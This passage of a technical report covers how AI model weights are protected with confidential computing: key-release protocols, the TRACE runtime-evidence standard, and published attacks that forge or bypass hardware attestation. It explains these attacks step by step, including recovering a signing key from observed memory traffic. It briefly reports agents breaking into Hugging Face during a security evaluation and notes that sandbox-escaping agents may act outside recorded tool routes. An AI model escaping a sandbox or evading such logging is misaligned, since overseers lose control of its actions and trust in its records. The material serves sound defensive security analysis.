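The changed measurement represents a modified serving program, but it could equally represent a legitimate security patch. The hospital could not start a patched version until the builder and custodian had approved its measurement and the broker had accepted the new conditions. This gives the builder control but makes the hospital depend on the builder for prompt updates.

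Pogorelec notes that the broker and the workload in this example run in one ordinary Python process with a placeholder key. The example uses no protected machine, and the program generates its own evidence, so whoever runs it can report any measurement. The refusal shows that the broker correctly compares the reported measurement with the list. On a real server, the processor's signature has to prevent the owner from reporting an approved measurement for unapproved software.

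### What OPAQUE has tested

WCM comes with 91 conformance cases, which check whether software follows the specification. They cover manifest signatures, key release, custody while the model runs, and derivative lineage (how a model is connected to versions adapted from it). OPAQUE sorts the cases into four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10, and its own reference software passed all of them. Siddique calls this a self-test, not independent certification.

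The test cases use synthetic certificates. OPAQUE created a stand-in for the chip manufacturer's root certificate, and the tests check whether the software follows a chain of signatures back to it. This is a sensible way to find logic errors, since anyone can repeat the tests on a laptop. But no test includes a signature from a real Intel or AMD processor, and the suite skips the cryptographic checks on GPU evidence. The missing GPU checks are a serious gap for a large model, because the GPU holds the decrypted weights while it computes.

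OPAQUE separately reports that it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers hosted by Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. These runs are better evidence that the protocol works with real chips, but they come from the company that wrote the specification. They also don't test the case WCM was designed for, in which a customer with physical access to the server tries to defeat the protocol. The most serious version of that problem, which Pogorelec mentions, is that a broker cannot distinguish a genuine chip's signature from one made with a key that an attacker extracted from a chip. The section on TEE.fail and DDRop describes how researchers extracted such keys.

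OPAQUE also reports that its software kit builds reproducibly, with two independent builds producing identical output across 5,948 files. The match does not test the design, because both builds used the same source and would contain any mistakes in it.

### Withdrawing access later

The builder may want to stop a deployment after the broker has released the key, for instance because a licence has expired or somebody has found a flaw in the serving software. WCM therefore requires the serving program to renew its permission at set intervals. If the program fails to renew in time, it must stop answering requests and wipe the key from memory.

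With hourly renewal, a withdrawal takes effect within an hour, but the hospital's model also shuts down if the broker is unreachable for more than an hour. Daily renewal would tolerate longer outages but could leave a withdrawn model running for up to a day.

A customer could try to keep a withdrawn model in several ways. The serving program needs a clock to determine when its permission runs out, and a customer who controlled that clock could hold the time back. The program also has to carry out the wipe itself. Siddique writes that a change of state in Python code cannot establish that a production system has erased its memory. Even after the key was wiped, the decrypted weights would stay in CPU and GPU memory until the program cleared them. Renewal rules also cannot recover a copy already taken out of the TEE.

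### Why a check at launch may need repeating

If the broker checked only the launch measurement at renewal, the renewal would succeed even if an attacker had taken over the serving program since launch, because the takeover would leave that measurement unchanged.

Spina and colleagues propose repeated checks, called continuous attestation, to catch such an attack. Their draft divides the evidence into three layers: the platform (the chip and its firmware), the image (the software loaded into the TEE) and the runtime state (what the software has done since). A failure in any layer ends trust in the whole machine. Unusual behaviour by an application can also produce an alert without ending trust, so that operators can learn what is normal before they start blocking anything.

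An attacker who controls the network could block reports of a failure, so the draft treats silence as a failure too. If a machine stops reporting for twice the normal interval, which is two minutes at the default of 60 seconds, the system reports a failure and withdraws trust. Every report has a signature and a number that only increases, so nobody can replay an old good result. The numbering restarts after a reboot, and the relying party then has to discard its earlier trust and repeat the full check.

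The relying party can request an extra check at any time, such as after a warning about a new attack. A failed check cancels all earlier statements that the machine complied with its policy, even those that have not expired. A key broker could use the same result to refuse the next renewal.

Two weaknesses remain. The first is that the program that collects the evidence runs inside the TEE, because the raw material can be gigabytes of private memory. This partly brings back the problem of software checking itself. The draft allows the program that evaluates the evidence to run either in a container beside the application or at a higher privilege level in the same protected hardware. The higher privilege level is safer, because containers share a kernel and an attacker who controls it could interfere with both. The second weakness is that the basic kernel checks miss some methods of redirecting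 kernel functions, because these methods leave the measured tables unchanged. The draft requires vendors to disclose this gap if their products have it.

The other weakness is that an attacker could copy the weights between checks. A 100-gigabyte weight file takes 80 seconds to copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection and 8 seconds over a 100-gigabit one. If checks run a minute apart, the faster copy could start and finish between two of them. Continuous attestation can limit how long a compromised machine keeps handling prompts, but protecting the weights also requires restricting what the machine can send out.

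### TRACE and the standards it combines

WCM controls whether a model may start, while TRACE gives outsiders evidence of how it ran. OPAQUE launched TRACE in June 2026, with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) as co-developers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* reports that OPAQUE explained the need for TRACE by citing a recent incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation. OPAQUE argued that written policies and sandbox settings do not prove which controls remained in force or what a system did.

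A TRACE record uses the roles of the RATS architecture and combines several other standards:

- **EAT** (Entity Attestation Token) is an IETF format for a signed set of claims about a device or program. The whole TRACE record is an EAT.
- **SLSA** (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines how to record where and how a build service produced a program, with levels for how well the service protects that record.
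- **SCITT** (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust) is an IETF design for logs of signed statements to which entries can be added but not removed.
- **SPIFFE** (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) gives each running program a name and credentials that other programs can check.
- **EAR** (EAT Attestation Result) is a format in which a verifier reports its conclusion about attestation evidence.

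Using existing standards makes TRACE easier to adopt, because cloud providers and security vendors already have tools for some of them. It also means that one record combines statements that come from different parties and deserve different degrees of trust.

### Which fields the hardware supports

A field in such a record is attested if the processor measured the value or included it in the report it signed. It is asserted if software, a service or a person supplied the value. The signature on the finished record covers both kinds. For an asserted field, the signature shows which key signed the claim and that nobody has changed it since, but the claim may have been false when it was signed.

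TRACE's project page has a sample record for an agent that processes payments on an AMD server. The page does not label the record's fields as attested or asserted, so the division below is based on what an AMD processor can measure.

| Field | Value in the sample | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime | AMD SEV-SNP and a launch measurement | Attested by the processor |
| Record key | A public key | Attested if the processor's report includes the key or its hash |
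| Model | Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic, with a version and a hash of the weights | Asserted by the software that writes the record |
| Policy | A hash, version 1.2.0 and the mode "enforce" | Asserted by the same software |
| Data class | "confidential" | Asserted by whoever labelled the data |
| Tool transcript | A hash and a count of three calls | Asserted by the software that handled the calls |
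| Build provenance | SLSA level 2, the build service and a hash | Asserted by the build service |
| Appraisal | "affirming," with the verifier and its policy | Asserted by the verifier after checking the evidence |
| Subject | The agent's SPIFFE name | Asserted by an identity service |
| Time of issue | A number of seconds | Asserted from a clock |
| Transparency | A link to a log entry | Asserted by the log's operator |

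Only the runtime field is attested in every case. The AMD processor measures the virtual machine's memory at launch, so the measurement covers software loaded later only if the measured part checks that software first. If the processor's report also covers the record key, and the key's private half stays inside the TEE, a signature made with that key shows that the record came from the measured machine. Otherwise, somebody could copy a genuine measurement into a record written elsewhere.

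Asserted fields can still be reliable if the hardware measured the software that fills them in. To verify the policy hash, for example, a reader first checks that the launch measurement matches a known program. The reader or an auditor then examines that program's source code to confirm that it hashes the policy file it loads and blocks any action the policy forbids. The hash and the word "enforce" are good evidence if the code does this, but if nobody has examined the code, they are only the program's description of itself.

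How far a reader can trust the model field depends on where the model runs. If it runs inside the measured machine, the serving program can hash the weights as it loads them. An agent that reaches Claude over the internet never handles the weights, so it could only copy a hash that Anthropic supplied. The record would look the same in both cases, so a careful reader would ask where the hash was computed and, for a remote model, would want attestation from the machine that ran it.

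The tool transcript has a similar limit. TRACE's reference software enforces policy at the point where an agent calls a tool through MCP (Model Context Protocol), a common way of connecting models to tools, and it can record only the calls that pass through that point. An agent that found another route, such as a flaw that let it run commands directly, could act without adding to the transcript. This matters in the Hugging Face example because agents that break out of their sandbox are likely to use routes that nobody planned to record. The best protection is to block every other route and include that restriction in the measured software.

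The data class is the weakest field. The processor cannot determine whether a file is confidential, and the sample contains nothing a reader could use to check the label. Build provenance and appraisal are stronger because the services behind them can sign their own statements, though a reader must still decide whether to trust those services. The sample result from the Azure draft showed that an overall status of "affirming" can hide components that are out of date or have no reference value.

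The agent's name depends on how the identity service works. According to Spina and colleagues, the usual software for issuing SPIFFE names checks information about the platform and how it schedules programs, which does not meet their requirements for hardware-backed evidence. Operators can fix this by issuing and renewing a program's credentials only while its machine passes attestation.

The sample's time of issue converts to 23 June 2025, but the link to its log entry has the date 23 June 2026. The mistake is harmless in an invented record, but a signature would have preserved the wrong date without revealing the error. The sample also has no nonce, although EAT has a field for one, so a reader would need the log entry or other evidence to tell a record of today's run from an old one.

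### Checking a record, and noticing a missing one

The project page overstates what a reader can do with the sample when it describes each field as independently verifiable without contacting the issuer. A reader can check a document against its hash only if they have the document. An auditor with the policy file and the full transcript can confirm that they match the record, but the record alone shows little about what the policy allowed or what the three tool calls did. The sample also includes the launch measurement without the processor's signed report, so a reader would have to obtain that report separately or rely on the verifier's conclusion.

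*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes an IETF format that would hold more of the content, including messages, tool calls, system events and the model's reasoning traces. It works with both SCITT logs and RATS evidence. A file in this format would be much more useful in an investigation, but it would also contain the prompts and medical records that confidential computing is supposed to protect. A hospital could reasonably prefer to publish only a hash and show the full file to an auditor.

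The public log makes it hard to change or delete a record, but it cannot reveal a run for which nobody submitted one. An operator could log every run except the one that went wrong. Numbering the records in sequence would expose gaps, and the MITRE draft's rule that silence counts as failure would help for machines that should report continuously.

*Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents* (Mboizi, 2026) adds limits from the project's own documentation. TRACE does not protect a TEE against side channels or record a model's internal reasoning, and a valid record does not prove that the model's decisions were correct, safe or lawful. These limits cast doubt on the claim by OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, that general use of TRACE would let people control what agents may do and prove what they did. At best, a record can prove which controls were in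 place on the measured machine and which actions passed through them.

### Who controls the format

In August 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts Linux and many other open-source projects, announced that OPAQUE had contributed TRACE and that the foundation would provide vendor-neutral governance. The argument for neutral governance is strong because customers, auditors and regulators would use TRACE records to judge the products of the companies that produce those records. If one of those companies controlled the format, it could define the required evidence to suit its own product. Siddique said that under the foundation "no single company gets to define what counts as proof." A shared format would also spare auditors from learning a different one for every cloud and chip.

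OPAQUE has commercial reasons to promote this format. When it announced its latest funding round on the website of Intel's investment arm, it described its product as "runtime proof" that data stayed private and that policies were enforced, which is close to the purpose of a TRACE record. The company also created the conference where TRACE was launched and now runs it jointly with the Linux Foundation, according to a June release from OPAQUE (2026). The specification may still be sound, and companies that build such systems often know best what a format needs, but OPAQUE's commercial interest makes outside review more important than the number of supporters.

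The early draft's origins still show in its list of supported platforms, which contains Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, the NVIDIA H100 and "opaque," for which users have to contact the maintainers. General support for other confidential GPUs will not come before version 0.2. The project also runs the public registry and supplies the reference software, so a user could depend on the same group for the format, the program that writes records and the log that stores them.

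The new governance arrangements are not yet clear either. The project first planned to submit TRACE to the Agentic AI Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation. According to the August announcement, the Coalition for Secure AI would instead host the technical work. Infosecurity Magazine later learned that the Linux Foundation and OPAQUE had removed all mention of the coalition from their statements, and the Linux Foundation issued a correction to its press release. The announcement does not explain who can approve changes to the specification or how they will settle disagreements, and neutral governance depends in practice on those rules.

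The announcement's one measure of interest in TRACE is nearly 135,000 downloads of its software package in ten weeks. Automated build systems can download the same package many times a day, so this figure is weak evidence of how many organisations use TRACE and no evidence that anyone relies on its records. A better test would be for a team outside OPAQUE to write software from the specification alone and check whether it accepts and rejects the same records as the existing package. Siddique argues for independent implementations of WCM as well. Such implementations would help expose rules that only OPAQUE's programmers know how to interpret.

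## TEE.fail and DDRop: attestation forged with cheap physical devices

WCM, TRACE and the hospital's key broker all rely on a signature that only the processor should be able to produce. In *TEE.fail* (October 2025), Chuang, Seto and colleagues extracted a signing key from an Intel server and used it to vouch for work that ran without protection. In *DDRop* (September 2026), De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues made an Intel server put its genuine signature on a false measurement.

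Both attacks used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a server's processor and one of its memory modules, and neither broke the encryption algorithm. TEE.fail worked because server chips encrypt identical data the same way every time, and DDRop worked because the chips cannot check whether the data they read back is the latest version.

### Encryption that repeats itself

Intel's servers encrypt a TEE's memory with a method called AES-XTS, in which the ciphertext (the encrypted data) depends on three things:

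ciphertext = E(key, address, data)

The memory encryption is deterministic, so if a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the same ciphertext crosses the wires to the memory module both times. In a technical paper on memory protection, Intel (2025) describes the method as a codebook that works on blocks of 16 bytes.

Suppose a hospital's program always stores a test result in the same block, as either "positive" or "negative". Someone watching the wires sees only two different ciphertexts there. Once the observer learns that one patient tested positive, they can read every later result at that address without the key. If the block held random data, the ciphertexts would almost never repeat and the observer would learn nothing.

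The software that produces digital signatures has a similar weakness. In ECDSA, a common signature scheme, each signature uses a secret number k once. To save time, the software cuts k into short pieces and looks up each piece in a small table of values that it has just calculated. A piece of four bits, for instance, needs a table of only 16 entries. Chuang and colleagues recorded the ciphertext of each entry as the software filled the table, then matched later reads against that record to recover k piece by piece. Anyone who knows k can calculate the signer's permanent key from one finished signature:

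private key = (s × k − h) / r (mod n)

Here r and s are the two halves of the signature, h is the hash of the signed message and n is a public constant. The researchers therefore needed to observe only one signing operation. Programmers have long written signing code so that its running time reveals nothing about the key, but this doesn't protect against someone who can see the memory traffic.

### What the stolen key could sign

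In the hospital example, one Intel enclave signs the quote and another certifies the key it signs with. Chuang and colleagues extracted the certifying key, which let them certify a signing key of their own and use it on any computer to sign any SGX or TDX quote. The server they took it from had the status "UpToDate", Intel's highest, so a customer who rejected every unpatched machine would still have accepted the forgeries. An engineer at Ritual, which is building a blockchain that uses TEEs, writes in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* that one forged quote passed at that level even though its measurements were nonsensical.

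The researchers then attacked dstack, a toolkit from the company Phala for running software in TDX machines. Two of its applications, a tool for hosting programming notebooks and a front end for a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any TEE. The researchers presented a genuine GPU report from a different computer as their own, without breaking the GPU's key.

Putting a hash of the right GPU report in the TDX evidence does not help here, because anyone who can forge that evidence can put any hash in it. The temporary public key in WCM fails for the same reason. The forger signs the broker's fresh challenge together with their own public key, and the broker then encrypts the model's key with that public key, so the forger can decrypt it.

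Two further demonstrations show that better protection for Intel's signing enclaves would not be enough. The team did not need Intel's key to attack Secret, a blockchain network that uses SGX to keep contracts private. It extracted a node's own key, which gave it the master key for the whole network. The team also extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors. Those chips have a feature that hides ciphertext from a malicious host, but it doesn't cover the wires to the memory.

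Chuang and colleagues report that their equipment, most of it second-hand, cost under $1,000, compared with about $170,000 estimated in earlier work. The low price matters because projects that rely on TEEs had often argued that physical attacks needed a laboratory and expensive instruments. The attacker must also control the server's operating system, which a dishonest operator already does.

### WireTap and Battering RAM

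TEE.fail extended WireTap, an attack that researchers at the same two universities, Georgia Tech and Purdue, had disclosed a month earlier. WireTap also matched repeated ciphertext to extract an Intel key, but only from SGX on servers with DDR4, the older generation of memory. According to the Ritual engineer's article, the team used a forged quote to join Secret's test network and received the secret from which the network derives its keys.

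Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, changed memory traffic instead of only watching it. Its interposer made two addresses lead to the same memory cell. Intel and AMD processors check for such duplicates when they start, so the device created them afterwards. According to Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, the attack let an attacker read and write SGX memory freely and forge attestation on AMD SEV-SNP.

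| Attack | Disclosed | Memory | What the device does | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | September 2025 | DDR4 | Observes repeated ciphertext | Under $1,000 |
| Battering RAM | Autumn 2025 | DDR4 | Redirects reads and writes | Under $50 |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | DDR5 | Observes repeated ciphertext | Under $1,000 |
| DDRop | September 2026 | DDR5 | Makes chosen writes disappear | $159 in parts |

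DDR5 handles commands differently, which blocks the duplicate addresses that Battering RAM used. For almost a year, owners of newer servers had reason to think an attacker could read their memory but not tamper with it. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop was the first active interposer attack on DDR5.

### DDRop: old data that still decrypts

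Memory freshness guarantees that the processor reads the latest data written to memory, not an older copy. It is separate from attestation freshness, which a nonce provides. A server can correctly sign a new nonce while reading old data that should have been replaced a minute earlier. De Meulemeester and colleagues compare encrypted memory without freshness to a locked notebook whose pages have no numbers or dates.

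Their device drops a chosen write to memory without the processor detecting it, so the old contents stay in place and decrypt normally. On Intel TDX, the team used this against the page tables, which determine what physical memory a virtual machine can reach. The TDX module keeps these tables out of the host's reach and fills each new one with blank entries when setting it up. If those writes are dropped, the table keeps its old contents, which the attacker has arranged to decrypt into useful entries. The attacker's own virtual machine can then reach any memory address in the server. This step worked every time.

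The team used that access to forge a launch measurement. In the toy boot at the start, an altered bootloader could falsify every later measurement but could not remove its own. DDRop removes that last safeguard, because the attacker can launch a virtual machine with a backdoor and overwrite its measurement with that of an approved system. The TDX module then issues a valid report, and a key broker that accepts it would release the model's key.

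A false quote made with DDRop is harder to deal with than one made with TEE.fail. If Intel learns that a key was stolen, it can revoke the key's certificate. But DDRop doesn't involve a stolen key, and the signature comes from the real machine.

The researchers also exposed the memory of someone else's virtual machine by corrupting the data that holds its debug setting. They lacked the victim's encryption key, so they could not choose the new value, but each attempt had a 50% chance of switching debug mode on. At least one of five attempts would succeed about 97% of the time. The host could then copy the victim's memory in readable form and restore the original data. A verifier that checked the debug flag before and after the attack would find it off both times.

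### Two Intel modes, and AMD

How much of this works depends on how the operator has configured TDX. In logical integrity mode, the default, the processor marks which memory belongs to protected machines but has no cryptographic check for changes. In cryptographic integrity mode, it stores a short code with every 64 bytes and checks the code when it reads them back.

| DDRop result on Intel TDX | Logical integrity | Cryptographic integrity |
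|---|---|---|
| Attacker's virtual machine reports an approved measurement | Yes | Yes |
| Attacker switches a victim to debug mode and reads its memory | Yes | No |

The optional mode blocks the attack on a victim because the code used to check memory depends on the encryption key, and each virtual machine has its own key. Data from the attacker's virtual machine fails the check in the victim's memory. But when the attacker forges a measurement, all the data comes from the attacker's own virtual machine and uses the right key, so it passes the check. The optional mode would make a hospital safer from a neighbour on the same server, but it would not protect the model owner from an operator who launches a fake copy of the approved system.

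DDRop reports a forged measurement on Intel TDX but claims less on AMD SEV-SNP. There, the attack can make a protected virtual machine continue with old data of the attacker's choosing. This is serious because the old data could include a permission that has since been withdrawn. The weaker result is little reassurance for AMD customers, since Battering RAM had already falsified AMD's attestation on DDR4 servers.

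The $159 covers the parts for one device, priced for a batch of ten, but not design work or assembly. An attacker needs control of the server's software and one short visit to install the board, and can do everything after that remotely.

### Why server chips gave up the stronger protection

Intel's first SGX chips, made for PCs, had neither weakness. They kept a counter for each piece of protected memory and increased it at every write. The encryption used the counter, so writing the same data again produced different ciphertext. An integrity check used it too, so an old copy of the data failed the check. Later chips without these counters lack both protections, so a device that only reads memory traffic and a device that discards writes can both succeed against them.

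An attacker could roll back the counters too, so the processor has to protect them with further counters, in a tree whose top stays inside the chip. Protected memory on client chips went up to 512 megabytes, according to Chuang and colleagues, and Intel wanted servers to support 1 terabyte, about 2,000 times as much. With one counter for every 64 bytes, a server would need about 17 billion counters instead of 8 million. If each counter in the tree covers eight below it, the tree grows from 8 levels to 12, and a single read may require checks at several of them. Keeping recently used counters on the chip reduces the delay from these checks but doesn't remove it.

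Large models illustrate why Intel made this choice. The weights of Qwen 3.5 take up nearly 400 gigabytes, about 800 times the protected memory of a client chip. The Battering RAM researchers, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), describe the same tradeoff, saying that current designs "omit cryptographic freshness checks in favor of larger protected memory sizes."

Even the short code in Intel's optional mode makes the memory somewhat less reliable, because the processor stores it in space that would otherwise hold error-correcting data. The code also has no counter, so an old piece of ciphertext still passes the check if it comes with its old code. A table in Intel's paper lists "No" for protection against replay by physical attackers in both modes. Intel published the paper in November 2025, ten months before the disclosure of DDRop.

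### Whether physical attacks should count

Intel and AMD say they do not promise protection against these attacks. Intel (2025), in a notice about WireTap and Battering RAM, says that its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality and no protection against tampering or replay by someone with physical access. The notice cites a 2021 paper that set out the same limits, and Intel did not plan to register the attacks as vulnerabilities. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) keeps that position for the newer servers. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigations because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks.

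The researchers reply that many customers buy the technology because they distrust the operator, who has physical access to the machines. Chuang and colleagues point to blockchain networks that let anyone with a trusted attestation status join from anywhere. One of their targets was BuilderNet, a system that assembles blocks of Ethereum transactions and handles millions of dollars a month. They showed how a malicious operator could use secret information to trade ahead of users without detection. De Meulemeester and colleagues add that even an honest provider may have a rogue technician, receive a tampered memory module or face a legal order to open its servers.

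The vendors did document that they exclude physical attacks, but a customer who receives a valid quote learns the processor's type, its patch level and the software's measurements, not who can open the case. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that TEEs separate the party that runs a chip from the party that secures it and the party whose data it handles. Excluding physical attacks partly undoes that separation, because the party that runs the chip must still guard it.

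Dionna Glaze, who worked on firmware transparency at Google until 2025, has a more modest view of the technology's purpose. In a passage that the Ritual engineer quotes, Glaze rejects the aim of removing the host from the trusted parties and says that confidential computing makes forced disclosure of customers' data "technically too expensive". That fairly describes a large, well-guarded cloud, where an insider would have to install a device in the right server without being noticed.

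It is a poor description of the case WCM addresses, where the customer has the server on its own premises. That customer has unlimited time and unguarded access to the server, and could gain a valuable model. On the Intel and AMD servers these attacks affect, WCM can stop a careless customer or a remote intruder, but a builder should not expect it to stop a customer willing to spend $1,000.

### Checking where a machine is

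The most developed remedy adds evidence of where the machine is. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) combines the TDX quote with a quote from a TPM whose certificate comes from the cloud provider. Both chips record the startup of the same virtual machine, so software inside it can check that the two records match. The certificate then indicates that the machine is in the provider's data centre. The team built the system on TDX servers in Google Cloud and proved, in a formal model, that an attacker who controls the host's software cannot pass off evidence from different machines as coming from one.

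The proof assumes that the provider running the data centre is honest. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a provider would lose more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain by attacking its own servers. This is plausible for a large company and an ordinary customer, but less convincing if a government compels the provider, or if one employee acts alone and the company never finds out. A server fitted with a DDRop board would also pass the check, because it is still in the right building. The design does not yet work on AMD chips, which lack registers for recording what a virtual machine loads after launch.

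Cloud providers differ in how much proof they already offer that a machine runs in their cloud. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* compares them and finds that Microsoft's Azure signs a statement confirming this, but the hardware measures Microsoft's own software layer, not the customer's system. Google's standard TDX machines had no such signature, and the author could start Google's published firmware on a private server and get attestation that looked the same as Google's.

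Intel has specified a more general solution, the Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which an operator signs the identifier of each processor it controls. Smaller hosting companies could use it too. When the article appeared, Intel had not released the tools for it, and AMD had announced nothing comparable.

### Approved processors and guarded rooms

Chuang and colleagues describe a stricter approach: a customer keeps a list of individual processors and releases secrets only to those. Every TDX quote carries an identifier unique to the chip. A forger who extracts a key from a server at home can sign valid quotes, but they will carry the identifier of a processor that is not on the list. For a model owner with a few hundred servers, this is probably the best protection against TEE.fail available now.

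Somebody has to decide which processors belong on the list and keep it current as servers fail and change hands. An industry alliance, also called Proof of Cloud, sends people to confirm that a provider controls specific hardware. This doesn't scale well, because they have to verify each processor. And if an attacker gains physical access to a listed machine after the inspection, its forged quotes will still be accepted.

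Both remedies therefore depend on the people who guard the room. The largest providers have armed guards, biometric locks and constant surveillance, so a stranger with an interposer is unlikely to get in. Since DDRop needs just one short visit, the more realistic danger is a person with a valid badge, or a memory module altered before delivery. Facility and supply-chain requirements, which the section on the SL5 standard covers, must address both.

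Blockchain networks have already accepted this dependence. The Ritual engineer found that every network that published a response to the 2025 attacks either already restricted who could operate a machine or added restrictions, rather than staying open to anyone with a valid quote.

### New memory encryption

Intel recommends the cryptographic integrity mode against attacks like Battering RAM. Existing fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 models with performance cores support it. Given the DDRop results, operators who share a server among customers should turn it on. The mode does not protect against TEE.fail, where the attacker only observes.

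Software can also make its data harder to recognise by mixing in random values. According to Intel's paper, doing this once only makes the attacker's codebook larger. The program has to change the random values at every write, which takes extra storage. This is practical for a signing key of a few dozen bytes but would be much harder for everything a model server keeps in memory.

Encryption that varies with every write, together with a freshness check, would address the cause of both attacks, but this requires new hardware. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the memory encryption of current processors with a microcode update, the usual way to repair a chip after sale. The researchers call for more work on how to provide the old guarantees for a terabyte of memory, and they expect interposer attacks to remain practical for the foreseeable future.

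## Attestation failures that need no physical access

Guards and locked rooms can keep an interposer out of a server, but they do not stop someone who already controls the server's software. In November 2026 researchers published Mior and SKYFALL, two attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP that a dishonest cloud operator could carry out without opening the case. Earlier that year, another group reported a weakness in how clients connect to attested machines, which an attacker can exploit even when all the attestation evidence is genuine.

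### Mior: protections written to the wrong memory

When an AMD server starts, a security processor on the chip fills in the Reverse Map Table, which records who owns each page of memory and what they may do with it. SEV-SNP uses this table to keep the host out of a customer's virtual machine. The security processor writes the table to main memory over the Infinity Fabric, the network that connects the parts of an AMD chip. XCA's *Mior* (2026), the project page of a team at ETH Zurich, explains that an attacker can change the routes on this network. AMD designed SEV-SNP to withstand a malicious hypervisor and BIOS (the server's startup firmware), but both help configure the routes.

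The team redirected the security processor's writes to the memory of a graphics card that the team controlled. It believes that the processor reads the values back to check them, and the card could return the right ones. Start-up therefore finished without errors, but part of the real table remained unset, including the entry that protects the table itself.

The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes two results. In one test, the team turned on debugging that a virtual machine's owner had disabled, then read and changed the machine's memory, succeeding in all 1,000 attempts. In the other, the team copied a harmless virtual machine's measurement into a malicious one, and the security processor signed reports that described the harmless one. DDRop gives an attacker the same kind of false evidence on an Intel server.

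The attacker needs control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, plus a device such as a graphics card. A cloud operator has all three, and AI servers usually contain suitable cards already. An outside intruder would find the attack harder, because the demonstrated attack required modifying the BIOS to leave the routing settings unlocked.

The team tested one processor, an EPYC 9135 from AMD's Zen 5 generation. It considers Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected but could not test them because it had no setup for changing their BIOS. AMD lists a fix in its SEV firmware dated 12 August 2026 and planned to give server makers new platform firmware in December. Fixes for embedded chips will come later.

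Mior is unlikely to be the last attack of this kind. Some of the same researchers had already corrupted the table in two other ways, and the fix for one of them, Fabricked, does not stop Mior. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* describes another attack, in which the hypervisor changes a setting so that the security processor may read old data from memory and lose a customer's recent changes. DDRop needed a circuit board to cause a similar loss. XCA argues that the network's configuration is too complex to test exhaustively or verify formally at scale, and calls for a new design.

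### SKYFALL: secrets left in the cache

A processor keeps recently used data in a cache, a small, fast memory of its own. To find data there quickly, AMD's processors predict its position from a short hash of its address, called a micro-tag. Different addresses can have the same micro-tag. For example, if the micro-tag were the last two digits of the address, 5142 and 8842 would match. The processor checks the full address afterwards, but an attacker can learn something about the wrongly selected data before that check finishes.

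In July 2025, AMD disclosed a group of flaws based on this effect. *SKYFALL*, by researchers at ETH Zurich and Google, shows that the earlier fixes left gaps. The processor also computes micro-tags for physical addresses and for its own internal memory, so an attacker can choose an ordinary address whose micro-tag matches one of those.

The hypervisor attacks a virtual machine by making it fail to start. By then the processor has put part of the machine's saved state in the cache, and the processor skips the usual cleanup. The researchers recovered register values and a disk-encryption key this way. They had modified the test machine to pause while the key was in the registers, which made the task easier. They say a real attacker could use a known technique called SEV-Step to advance the machine in small steps until the key appeared.

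SKYFALL requires control of the hypervisor but not of the BIOS. The researchers demonstrated it on EPYC server processors. AMD assigned it CVE-2026-40671 and listed a microcode fix dated 12 August. The company planned to give server makers platform firmware in November.

The attestation report can be entirely accurate during this attack, because the approved software is running on a genuine chip even while the host reads its key. The customer's only possible warning is the patch level in the report.

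Operators who move to Intel still have to patch. In *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday*, Kovacs (2026) counted more than 200 vulnerabilities in the advisories that Intel and AMD published that same week. These included critical vulnerabilities in Intel's TDX software, and some of the fixes were still pending or unavailable.

### A genuine machine and the wrong connection

Web browsers and most other internet software protect their connections with Transport Layer Security (TLS). Each connection opens with a handshake, in which the client and server agree on encryption keys and the server presents a certificate that ties its public key to a name. Attested TLS adds evidence about the server's hardware and software.

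Some versions of attested TLS replace the certificate with attestation evidence, so the client learns what software the machine runs but no longer learns whose machine it is. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) reports this problem in Intel's RA-TLS and in a draft IETF standard.

Suppose Alice runs the hospital's client program, Grace runs a genuine confidential virtual machine with the approved model server, and Mallory controls the network between them. If the evidence contains only a nonce, Mallory can relay it:

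1. Alice's client tries to connect to Grace's machine, but Mallory intercepts the connection and answers.
2. The client sends a nonce, which Mallory forwards to Grace's machine over a second connection.
3. Grace's machine signs evidence that includes the nonce, and Mallory passes it back.
4. The client finds the signature, measurement and nonce correct, and encrypts a patient's record with keys that it shares with Mallory.

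Putting a temporary public key in the evidence, as WCM does, stops this version of the attack as long as the private key stays inside Grace's machine. Sardar (2026) points out in slides that the protection fails if somebody else obtains the private key, either because an operator supplied it from outside or a bug leaked it. Mallory could then impersonate Grace's machine and present its genuine evidence. SKYFALL is one example of how a key could leak.

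If Mallory has compromised another machine that runs the same approved image, Mallory can also divert Alice's connection there without involving Grace's machine. Alice's client will accept the other machine's evidence because, without a certificate that names Grace, it can't distinguish the two machines.

### Seven bindings and one CVE

In *Intra-handshake.fail*, Sardar, Viacheslav Dubeyko of IBM and Jean-Marie Jacquet of the University of Namur studied relay attacks using ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), they tested seven ways of binding evidence to a connection, and none prevented relay attacks. The seven include the nonce and the temporary public key.

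The result covers attestation during the handshake and does not show that every possible binding fails. For the temporary key, it depends on the attacker having the private key. That assumption is reasonable to test because a security protocol should limit the damage from one leaked key.

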